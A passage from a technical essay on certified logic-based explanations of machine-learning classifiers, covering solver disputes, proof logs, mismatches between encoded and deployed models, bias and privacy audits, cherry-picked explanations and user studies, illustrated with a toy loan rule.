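| Explanation | Patients it covers | Can a condition be dropped? | Can a feature be dropped? |
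|---|---|---|---|
| age = 25 | everyone aged 25 | not a condition in the trees | no |
| over 5 and at most 30 | everyone in that age range | no | no |
| over 5 and not vaccinated | all unvaccinated patients over 5 | no | yes, vaccination |

The two sides disagree about the last row. Without "not vaccinated", the condition "over 5" would also cover a vaccinated 40-year-old, whom the model rejects, so neither condition can be dropped. But the patient's exact age alone would have been enough, so an explanation that uses two features is an error under the critics' definition.

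The same thing happens with contrastive sets. With exact values, {age} is the only minimal one. With conditions, the patient could lose the approval in two ways, by being 5 or younger or by being over 30 and vaccinated. The developers point out that {age} alone doesn't tell the patient which ages would change the answer; 26, for example, would not.

They also argue that conditions make a model's errors easier to find. A doctor who reads "age = 25" sees nothing wrong, but one who reads "over 5" may notice that the model would give the medication to children. This is a good argument, and the critics have made similar ones. The developers cite two of the critics' papers, the work on inflated explanations and *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025), which is about finding the explanation that covers the most inputs. PyXAI's documentation also states that its sufficient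 reasons consist of conditions, so the last row of the table is not a bug under that definition. However, a reader who sees only the feature names "age" and "vaccination" could wrongly conclude that the patient's vaccination status mattered even at her exact age.

The remaining disagreement is about the domain theory, the rules that connect the conditions, such as the rule that anyone over 30 is also over 5. Without these rules, a solver treats "over 30" and "over 5" as unrelated yes/no variables and can allow a patient who is over 30 but not over 5. In two of the critics' examples, one with a random forest and one with boosted trees, PyXAI had returned a contrastive set that could not change the class. The developers report that neither error occurs when the domain theory is used, "as it should be". But Audemard and colleagues describe the theory as an option that shortens abductive explanations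 and rules out impossible contrastive ones. If correct results depend on it, the program should require it or at least warn users who leave it off.

The COMPAS example in the documentation shows a milder effect. PyXAI returns a sufficient reason with seven conditions, all upper limits, then displays it as limits on five features. At least two of the seven must therefore be looser limits already implied by a stricter one on the same feature. They are redundant for any real person, but not for a solver that treats the conditions as independent.

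The type of error narrows down its cause. Leaving out the domain theory only adds impossible inputs to the check, so a set that passes is sufficient for real inputs too. Replacing a range with an exact value inside it also preserves sufficiency. Neither can explain an insufficient set:

| Reported error | Can the use of conditions cause it? | Can a missing domain theory cause it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
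| Set is not sufficient | no | no | developers confirmed and fixed the tie-breaking bug |
| Sufficient but not minimal | yes | yes | dispute over the specification |
| Contrastive set cannot change the class | no | yes | correct with the theory in the developers' tests; dispute over whether users must supply it |
| Contrastive but not minimal | yes | no | dispute over the specification |

Version 1.1.1 of PyXAI contains the fix, and the developers published three small programs that reproduce the critics' examples. They write that the right definitions change the picture "a lot", but they give no new error rates. Rerunning the original tests on the fixed version, with the domain theory switched on and minimality defined over conditions, would show how many errors remain.

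### Proofs that another program can check

A second solver makes a shared mistake less likely, but it still has to be trusted. A proof log removes much of that need. When a SAT solver reports that no counterexample exists, it can also write down the steps by which it reached the contradiction, and a separate program then checks each step. For the loan rule and {A, I}, the log could look like this:

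1. A, because the explanation fixes it.
2. I, because the explanation fixes it.
3. Not A or not I, because the rule declines.
4. Not A, or not S, or not G, because the rule declines.
5. Not I, from lines 1 and 3.
6. Contradiction, from lines 2 and 5.

Lines 1 to 4 are the formula, and lines 5 and 6 are the proof. The proof doesn't use line 4, so the approval doesn't depend on savings or a guarantor. Logs for real models can be enormous, but a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, so it can be far simpler than the solver. An explainer could deliver such a log with one counterexample for each fixed feature. The recipient could then confirm sufficiency and minimality without trusting the solver or the search.

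The log doesn't show that the formula describes the model. In the four-tree forest, a solver could correctly prove that no application matching {A, I} gets three votes to decline, and the explanation would still be wrong.

The alternative is to prove once that the explainer itself is correct. Hurault and Marques-Silva did this for monotone classifiers in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (2023). They used Coq, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of proofs that people write in a formal language. They proved the algorithms from *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) correct and used Coq to extract a working program from the proofs. They also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family, which they call stable classifiers. Their experiments with the extracted code indicate that the approach scales.

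Monotone classifiers are a natural place to start because their explainer needs no solver or encoding, only two runs of the classifier per check. But the theorem assumes that the classifier is monotone. Suppose the bank starts declining applicants who have a guarantor but no savings. To check {A, I}, the program tests 1100 and 1111. The bank approves both, so the program reports that {A, I} is sufficient, even though the bank now declines 1101. The program still works as proved, but the theorem no longer applies because the bank's new rule isn't monotone.

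In 2024 Marques-Silva described certified explanations as an initial effort limited to monotone classifiers and left other explanation tasks to future research. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) takes up one of those tasks, listing a prediction's explanations, but still for monotone classifiers. For tree ensembles and neural networks, checking a proof for each explanation seems more practical than proving a whole explainer correct, because the solvers are large and change often.

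### When the encoded model is not the deployed one

Both kinds of proof concern a mathematical description of the model, but the applicant's decision comes from software, which can differ from that description in several ways.

An explainer that encodes the wrong rule for combining trees can prove a guarantee for a prediction that the deployed forest doesn't make. Izza and colleagues distinguish forests in which each tree has one vote from forests with weighted votes, such as scikit-learn's. Suppose three trees give approval probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The forest approves by majority vote, two to one, but declines if it averages the probabilities, because the average is 0.43.

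An update to a library can introduce a similar error without anyone changing the model. XGBoost adds a starting value, the base score, to the trees' total. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, recent versions of XGBoost changed how they store this value, which made PyXAI's predictions and explanations incorrect until its developers fixed the problem in version 2.0.0. In a two-class model, XGBoost first converts the base score p to ln(p / (1 − p)), so a base score of 0.2 becomes −1.39. If the fixed features guarantee only that the trees' total is at least 1, an explainer that ignores the base score will certify the positive class, although the deployed model's score can be as low as −0.39. With more than two classes, XGBoost adds the base score to every class's score, so leaving it out doesn't change which class scores highest.

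The simplest way to catch errors in the encoding is to run the encoded model and the deployed model on the same few thousand inputs and compare their predictions. This quickly reveals a wrong voting rule or a missing constant, but it can't prove that the two models are identical. Random inputs may never produce a tie, so ties need their own tests. For models with a handful of yes/no features, a program can compare the two on every possible input and also test the explainer against a complete truth table.

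Rounding is harder to detect. Solvers often use exact arithmetic, while deployed models round after every operation. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives slightly more than 0.6, but adding 0.2 to 0.3 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.6. The order of the additions can thus determine which side of the threshold a close score falls on. Rounding can also send an input down a different branch of a tree. The number 0.1 is slightly larger in 32-bit than in 64-bit form. If a tree stores the threshold 0.1 in 32 bits and tests whether a feature is below it, a value of 0.1 passes in 64-bit form but fails if the software first converts it to 32 bits.

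A safety margin protects against errors in the sum. The program checks whether a rival class can come within, say, 0.001 of the predicted class's score. In the iris example that Izza and colleagues use, fixing the petal length leaves setosa at least 0.08 ahead of versicolor, and rounding errors in a sum of two leaf values are thousands of times smaller than that. The margin doesn't help if an input takes a different branch in the encoding than in the deployed model, so the encoding also has to store thresholds and inputs with the same precision as that model.

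Before most models receive a person's data, software rescales numbers, fills in missing values and splits categories into yes/no features. An explanation of the model alone describes the resulting features. Suppose the bank's form asks for monthly income and the software sets I to true if it is at least 3,000. If a later version of the form asks for annual income but the software keeps the old threshold, nearly everyone with an income will count as having a sufficient one. The proof for {A, I} remains valid, but "a sufficient income" no longer means what the applicant thinks it does. To cover such errors, the encoding has to include the preprocessing, and the audit has to start from what the applicant entered.

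An explanation also applies to only one version of the model. After an update, each saved counterexample for minimality can be retested with one run of the model, but sufficiency needs a new proof. If the updated model declines applicants with a guarantor but no savings, it still declines 0111 and 1000, so both counterexamples still hold. But {A, I} is no longer sufficient, because the model now declines 1101. The bank should therefore store an identifier for the exact model and preprocessing code with every explanation, so that an auditor can tell which decisions the proof covers.

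## What a certified explanation lets its reader conclude

Suppose the audit succeeds, so that the bank has proved that {A, I} is a minimal explanation for approving the applicant with all four features, and the encoded rule matches the deployed one. The proof supports predictions about other applications, but people are likely to draw several further conclusions that it does not support.

### Predicting other cases

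According to *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity in Tech Workplaces* (2026), the explanation guarantees that anyone with the same values on the features in the set gets the same prediction. A friend with a clean record and a sufficient income can therefore count on approval, whatever her savings, as long as the bank keeps the same rule. If the guarantee covers only a restricted range of inputs, her application must also fall within that range.

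The prediction also lets people catch errors. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev imagine two friends, Bessie and Clive, who apply to the same bank. The bank's software declines Clive, citing his age (between 30 and 45) and his income (between 50,000 and 70,000). It approves Bessie and cites the same two ranges. Model-agnostic tools can produce such pairs. If the bank had presented these conditions as sufficient, the friends could prove both explanations wrong by comparing their letters, without access to the model.

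Some statements about changes are also safe. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with only one minimal explanation. By this standard, the bank can't tell the applicant with all four features that it approved her because of her clean record and income, since {A, S, G} would also have been enough. But it can tell her that it would approve her even if she had no savings, because she has a clean record and an income. Without savings, {A, I} would be the only minimal explanation for approving her.

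### Conclusions that the proof does not support

A proof of sufficiency doesn't show that the decision was right. The loan rule approves everyone with a clean record and an income, including people who will default. If the bank has recorded a stranger's arrears under an applicant's name, {A} is a valid explanation for declining the application as recorded. She can use the explanation to find which entry to dispute, but the proof doesn't show that the entry is wrong.

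A certified explanation also does not show that the features it omits played no part. {A, I} leaves out savings and the guarantor, although those two could have replaced the income. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* suggests a way to judge how well one explanation represents the others. If nearly all its features are necessary, and it contains nearly all the relevant ones, no other minimal explanation can differ from it much. {A, I} does poorly on this test because only one of its two features is necessary and it omits two of the four relevant features.

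Readers may well make this mistake. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) warns that people over-interpret what an explanation leaves unspecified. The study used other formats, such as feature importance and counterfactuals, but a sufficient set also leaves much unspecified.

The reader also cannot learn from the proof how the model computes its answer. The bank could run the loan rule as a logical formula or as the linear score that leads to the same sixteen decisions, and every applicant would have the same minimal explanations. Darwiche makes this a principle of his theory, which represents a classifier only by the inputs that belong to each class. Finding out what a network's neurons compute requires a different method.

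Finally, an explanation of a refusal doesn't tell the applicant what to change. For an applicant with arrears and no income, savings or guarantor, {A} is a minimal explanation of the refusal, so she may expect a loan once she has paid off the arrears. But the bank will decline her again, because a clean record is not enough for approval. To find out what could get her the loan, she needs a contrastive set, in her case {A, I} or {A, S, G}.

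### A change on the form and a change in life

Even a correct statement about a change can be bad advice. Suppose the bank tells the applicant with all four features that {A, S, G} was enough. She concludes that she can quit her job and still get a loan next year. Without an income she spends her savings, and the bank declines her new application. The guarantee was correct, but it covered an application with no income and unchanged savings, and her savings depended on her income.

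The core of the causal critique is that logical and causal sufficiency follow different rules, as Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. In logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. If a clean record is necessary for a loan, an approval is enough to infer that the applicant has a clean record, but approving her doesn't cause her record to be clean. For causal sufficiency, they use a definition by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which is the probability that, in cases where neither x nor y occurred, y would have occurred if someone had brought x about.

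Their own framework can express both kinds of sufficiency. It measures the probability that the model gives a certain output when a condition holds, over a distribution of inputs (the "context") that the user specifies. The context can consist of inputs with some values replaced, or it can include the further effects of an intervention.

In one of their examples, a model wrongly classified the film review "read book forget movie" as positive. To test which words were enough to produce that classification, they replaced the others with "plate", because the model rated the usual placeholder for an unknown word as positive on its own. They found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were enough together. This result covers only the review with "plate" in place of "book", so it does not guarantee the same classification for every possible word in that position.

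In another example, a model rated a 23-year-old man with a skilled job as a bad credit risk. When each feature could change independently, the suggested changes included a highly skilled job and a loan of 30 months instead of 45. Watson and colleagues then assumed a causal diagram in which a change in one feature affects others. The smallest suggested change was then to be 24 years old, because age influences several other features in the diagram. They had set the required probability of success to zero, so the suggested changes could improve his rating but might not do so reliably. A wrong diagram would also produce wrong advice, and this one was only an illustration.

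Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern made a related proposal for image classifiers in 2024, based on Halpern's theory of actual causality. His definition of an explanation includes both a necessity and a sufficiency condition, and it depends on which situations the person asking considers possible. For example, if a loan applicant already knows that the bank accepts applications only from people without arrears, the explanation may need to mention only her income.

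Researchers in formal explainability can reply that they mean to explain the model's input-output behaviour, not the applicant's circumstances. The classifier computes its answer only from the entries on the form. Changing an entry and running the classifier again is already an intervention, and predicting its result doesn't require knowing how income affects savings. Watson and colleagues partly agree. They reject the view that non-causal uses of sufficiency are "incorrect and misleading", and their framework includes logical sufficiency as a special case. The reply is convincing when the question is about the model, as in an audit, but it fails when the bank offers the explanation as advice, because advice depends on what happens to the other entries when the applicant changes one.

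### Auditing for bias

Sufficient sets can help show whether a model discriminates, because discrimination is partly a matter of the model's input-output behaviour. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, can alter it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its minimal sufficient sets contains a protected feature.

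If some minimal explanation contains no protected feature, fixing the features in it guarantees the class however the protected features vary, so the decision doesn't depend on them. Conversely, if the decision doesn't depend on the protected features, fixing all the other features is enough to guarantee the class. Dropping any that are unnecessary leaves a minimal explanation without a protected feature.

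Suppose the guarantor is a protected feature, because applicants from poor families rarely have one. {A, I} then shows that the decision on the applicant with all four features is unbiased, since the bank would have approved her with or without a guarantor. One explanation without protected features is enough to show this, and the auditor doesn't have to search for one. The auditor can determine whether the decision is biased with a single sufficiency check that fixes all the unprotected features and leaves all the protected ones free.

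This check has to vary the protected features together. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades who also meet at least one of three conditions: they passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. His two minimal explanations are good grades with being male, and good grades with the hometown. Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased. But the college would still admit him if only his gender or only his hometown were different, so an auditor who tested one protected feature at a time would miss the bias.

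A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. A second theorem shows that this happens exactly when at least one of its decisions, biased or not, has a minimal explanation that contains a protected feature. For the applicant with all four features, {A, S, G} is such an explanation. Because it is minimal, {A, S} is not sufficient, so the bank must decline someone with a clean record and savings. That person has neither income nor guarantor, and the bank would approve her if she had a guarantor. The decision to decline her is therefore biased, although the decision being explained is not.

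This argument depends on minimality. {A, I, G} is also sufficient for the first applicant, but the guarantor is unnecessary for that decision, so its presence proves nothing about the rule. An auditor who finds a protected feature in an explanation should therefore ask for a counterexample showing that the feature is needed.

A single explanation cannot prove that a classifier is unbiased, because the theorem covers all explanations of all decisions. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes that even one decision can have exponentially many explanations and recommends working with the complete reason instead. If a solver can handle the model, it can check for bias directly by comparing two copies of the model whose inputs differ only in protected features.

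A decision can pass this audit and still be objectionable. If the bank never records gender, no explanation can contain it, and every decision passes even if income is closely correlated with gender. The result depends on which features the auditor lists as protected, and Darwiche and Hirth's examples include zip codes.

Restrictions on the guarantee can also hide a dependence on a protected feature. Suppose the guarantor is the protected feature and a rule uses only that feature, but the auditor adds the constraint that applicants have a guarantor exactly when they have savings. Savings alone, {S}, is then a minimal explanation, so the decision passes the bias check. A distance limit can have the same effect. If the model stores gender as 0 or 1 and the guarantee covers changes of at most 0.1 per feature, it doesn't cover a change from one gender value to the other. A bias check should therefore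 let the protected features take all their values, without constraints that tie them to other features.

The same reasoning applies to privacy. *Beyond Verification* (2025) calls a decision "fully open" if at least one of its explanations uses no private features, and regards such decisions as safe for privacy. Suppose that having a guarantor is private. The approval of the applicant with all four features is fully open, because someone who knows her record, income and savings could have predicted it and learns nothing about her guarantor. For an applicant with savings but no income, the approval reveals that she has a guarantor. But a fully open decision protects privacy only if the explanation the bank discloses uses no private features. If the bank sends the first applicant the explanation {A, S, G}, anyone who reads the letter learns that she has a guarantor.

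### When the decision-maker chooses the explanation

Suppose the bank wants to hide its use of guarantors. It can run the deletion algorithm and always try to free the guarantor first. Every explanation it sends is still correct and minimal. Of the sixteen possible applications, six have a minimal explanation that includes the guarantor, but the bank mentions it in only two. In both, the applicant has a clean record and savings but no income; one has a guarantor and the other doesn't. Someone who reads only a few letters will probably never see a guarantor mentioned.

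*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies this problem for explanations that tell people what change would alter a decision. It defines cherry-picking as disclosing one explanation while withholding others that are better by an agreed criterion. In its example, Bob claims to prefer explanations with fewer changes, but gives Alice a longer one because the shorter one would reveal that the decision depended on gender. The paper concludes that an auditor can't rule out selective disclosure just by reproducing the reported explanation. This also applies to certified explanations, because the certificate covers the set but not why it was chosen.

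In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims ask how far someone could use explanations to defend a decision maliciously, whereas most research on explanations assumes that the people providing them act in good faith. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that an adversary can pick whichever plausible explanation suits their incentives, which makes it hard for judges and regulators to tell whether an explanation is acceptable. Certification rules out explanations that misstate what the model does, but the adversary can still choose among the true ones.

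A model's owner can have legitimate reasons to disclose little. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) proposes explanations that reveal only one of the possible reasons, because attackers can use fuller explanations against the model. Choosing which factors to disclose is difficult even for a well-meaning bank. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) observes that whoever selects the factors has to judge what is best for the recipient, and can do this well only by collecting more information about her life.

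Selection can also happen without any intention to hide something. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined which reason language models give when several rules each justify denying a request. In one condition, the first matching rule on the list decided the case. Anthropic's Haiku named that rule in 96% of the explanations that gave a single reason, compared with 39% expected by chance. Five open models did so in 36% to 55%. The rule they named most often was a ban on writing to unknown domains, which was never the first to match. They also gave one of the shortest valid reasons less often than if they had chosen among valid reasons at random. These explanations had no certificates, and checking that each stated reason was valid would not have revealed the pattern.

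The bank could announce its selection method in advance so that an auditor can rerun it. Rerunning it would reveal departures from the method, but not whether the method was designed to avoid explanations that mention guarantors. A better safeguard is to let the auditor ask directly whether the guarantor appears in any minimal explanation.

Legal duties to explain decisions leave much of this choice to the decision-maker. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone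 many of the high-risk rules, so the date for Article 86 may have changed. In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must give the specific principal reasons. None of these laws, as enacted, requires the stated factors to be sufficient for the decision. For example, a lender could tell an applicant with only a clean record that it declined her for lack of income. That reason is true but not sufficient for the refusal, because the loan rule approves people without an income who have a clean record, savings and a guarantor.

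### What people do with sufficient sets

A guarantee about matching cases is useful only if people apply it to those cases and not to others. The developers of Anchors tested this in 2018 with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw ten predictions, then one or two explanations, and tried to predict the model's answers for new cases. They could answer "I don't know". These are the results for two of the data sets:

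| Explanations seen | Census income: answered, correct when answered | Recidivism: answered, correct when answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 55% | 64%, 83% |
| One from LIME | 89%, 68% | 55%, 98% |
| One from Anchors | 43%, 100% | 25%, 98% |
| Two from LIME | 79%, 90% | 63%, 73% |
| Two from Anchors | 62%, 87% | 45%, 96% |

After seeing one Anchors rule for the census data, the students were right every time they answered, but they answered fewer than half the questions. With LIME they answered about 61% of all the questions correctly and about 28% incorrectly. The rule mainly helped the students recognize when not to guess, and it didn't help them predict more cases. They also took less time per prediction with the rule, 13 seconds compared with 28.5.

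Bassan and colleagues cite this experiment in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, along with another study from 2018 and one from 2022, as evidence that sufficient and contrastive sets help people predict a model's behaviour better than additive scores do. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) argues that if-then rules work well because people only have to match a case to the rule and draw the conclusion. But it also reports that Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found the opposite for tabular data, where LIME helped people predict the model's behaviour better than Anchors did.

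Later studies have used different tests. In *Beyond Attribution* (2024), 18 graduate students used explanations that described image predictions in terms of recognisable concepts. Those who saw sufficient conditions did better than those who saw importance scores, by 3.0% in how many cases they could judge and by 8.1% in accuracy. With so few participants, these differences are weak evidence.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study. Its eleven surveys about a loan model that favoured men had 818 valid participants, 438 of them in the comparison of existing tools. Anchors had the lowest average comprehension score, 23.0, and LIME had the highest, 41.2. However, participants had to identify which feature had the most predictive power and in which direction each feature pushed the decision. LIME displays this information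 and Anchors doesn't, so the test measured something that a sufficient set isn't meant to convey.

More worryingly, they found that people who saw Anchors explanations noticed less bias than those who saw LIME or SHAP. The average score was 11.9 for Anchors, 14.2 for LIME, and between 12.6 and 15.0 for two SHAP displays. Someone who relies on a few rules to notice discrimination may therefore miss it, even if nobody chose the rules to hide it.

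Opinions about rule-based explanations are also divided. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants called them useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that they were hard to understand, citing the lack of reasoning behind the rules. A proof of sufficiency wouldn't satisfy that complaint, because it shows that the rule holds for the model but not why anyone should use the rule to decide on loans.

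No published experiment appears to have tested the value of the certificate itself. The closest evidence comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, in which Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how accurate an explanation was. They showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. The highlight covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part that determined the class. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

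| Overlap | Correct predictions | Difference from full overlap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | |
| 85% | 62.5% | 0.31 (inconclusive) |
| 70% | 54.4% | 0.76 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 0.87 |

Large errors in the highlights clearly hurt, but the study couldn't settle whether raising correctness from 85% to 100% matters. Even with fully correct highlights, many participants stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern that determined the class. However, these highlights were not sufficient sets, and a partly misplaced highlight is a different kind of error from a rule with rare exceptions.

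A direct test would give one group certified rules and another group Anchors rules of the same length and form. Anyone who correctly applies a certified rule to a case it matches will always predict the model's output correctly, so this needs no experiment. The open questions are whether people recognise which cases match, whether they refrain from predicting the rest, and whether the word "certified" makes them trust the model's decisions more than they should.

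### Explanations with hundreds of pixels

Such a test would be hard to run with the verified explanations of MNIST digits, which can contain about 200 of an image's 784 pixels. A person can't check by eye whether another image has the same brightness at 200 positions, and few other images will. If the guarantee covers only small changes, it applies only to near copies of the original. The reader can conclude that small changes to the other pixels will not alter the class. An engineer can use that to test a camera system, but it doesn't give most people a reason for the prediction that they can understand.

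Watson and colleagues recommend describing the input at a higher level before explaining a prediction. They represented emails by components such as sender, recipient, subject and first sentence instead of the long lists of numbers that usually encode text. They doubt that explanations computed after training can help much with data that can't be described this way.

For a certified explanation, a program could similarly divide a photograph into twenty regions and fix or free each one as a unit. The deletion algorithm and the verifier work as before, and the result is a sufficient set of regions from which none can be dropped. This set will often fix more pixels than one chosen pixel by pixel, because one important pixel keeps its whole region fixed. But a person can look at five regions and recognize, for example, the wheels and windows of a car. The guarantee still concerns the brightness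 values in those regions, so it doesn't carry over to a photograph of another car.
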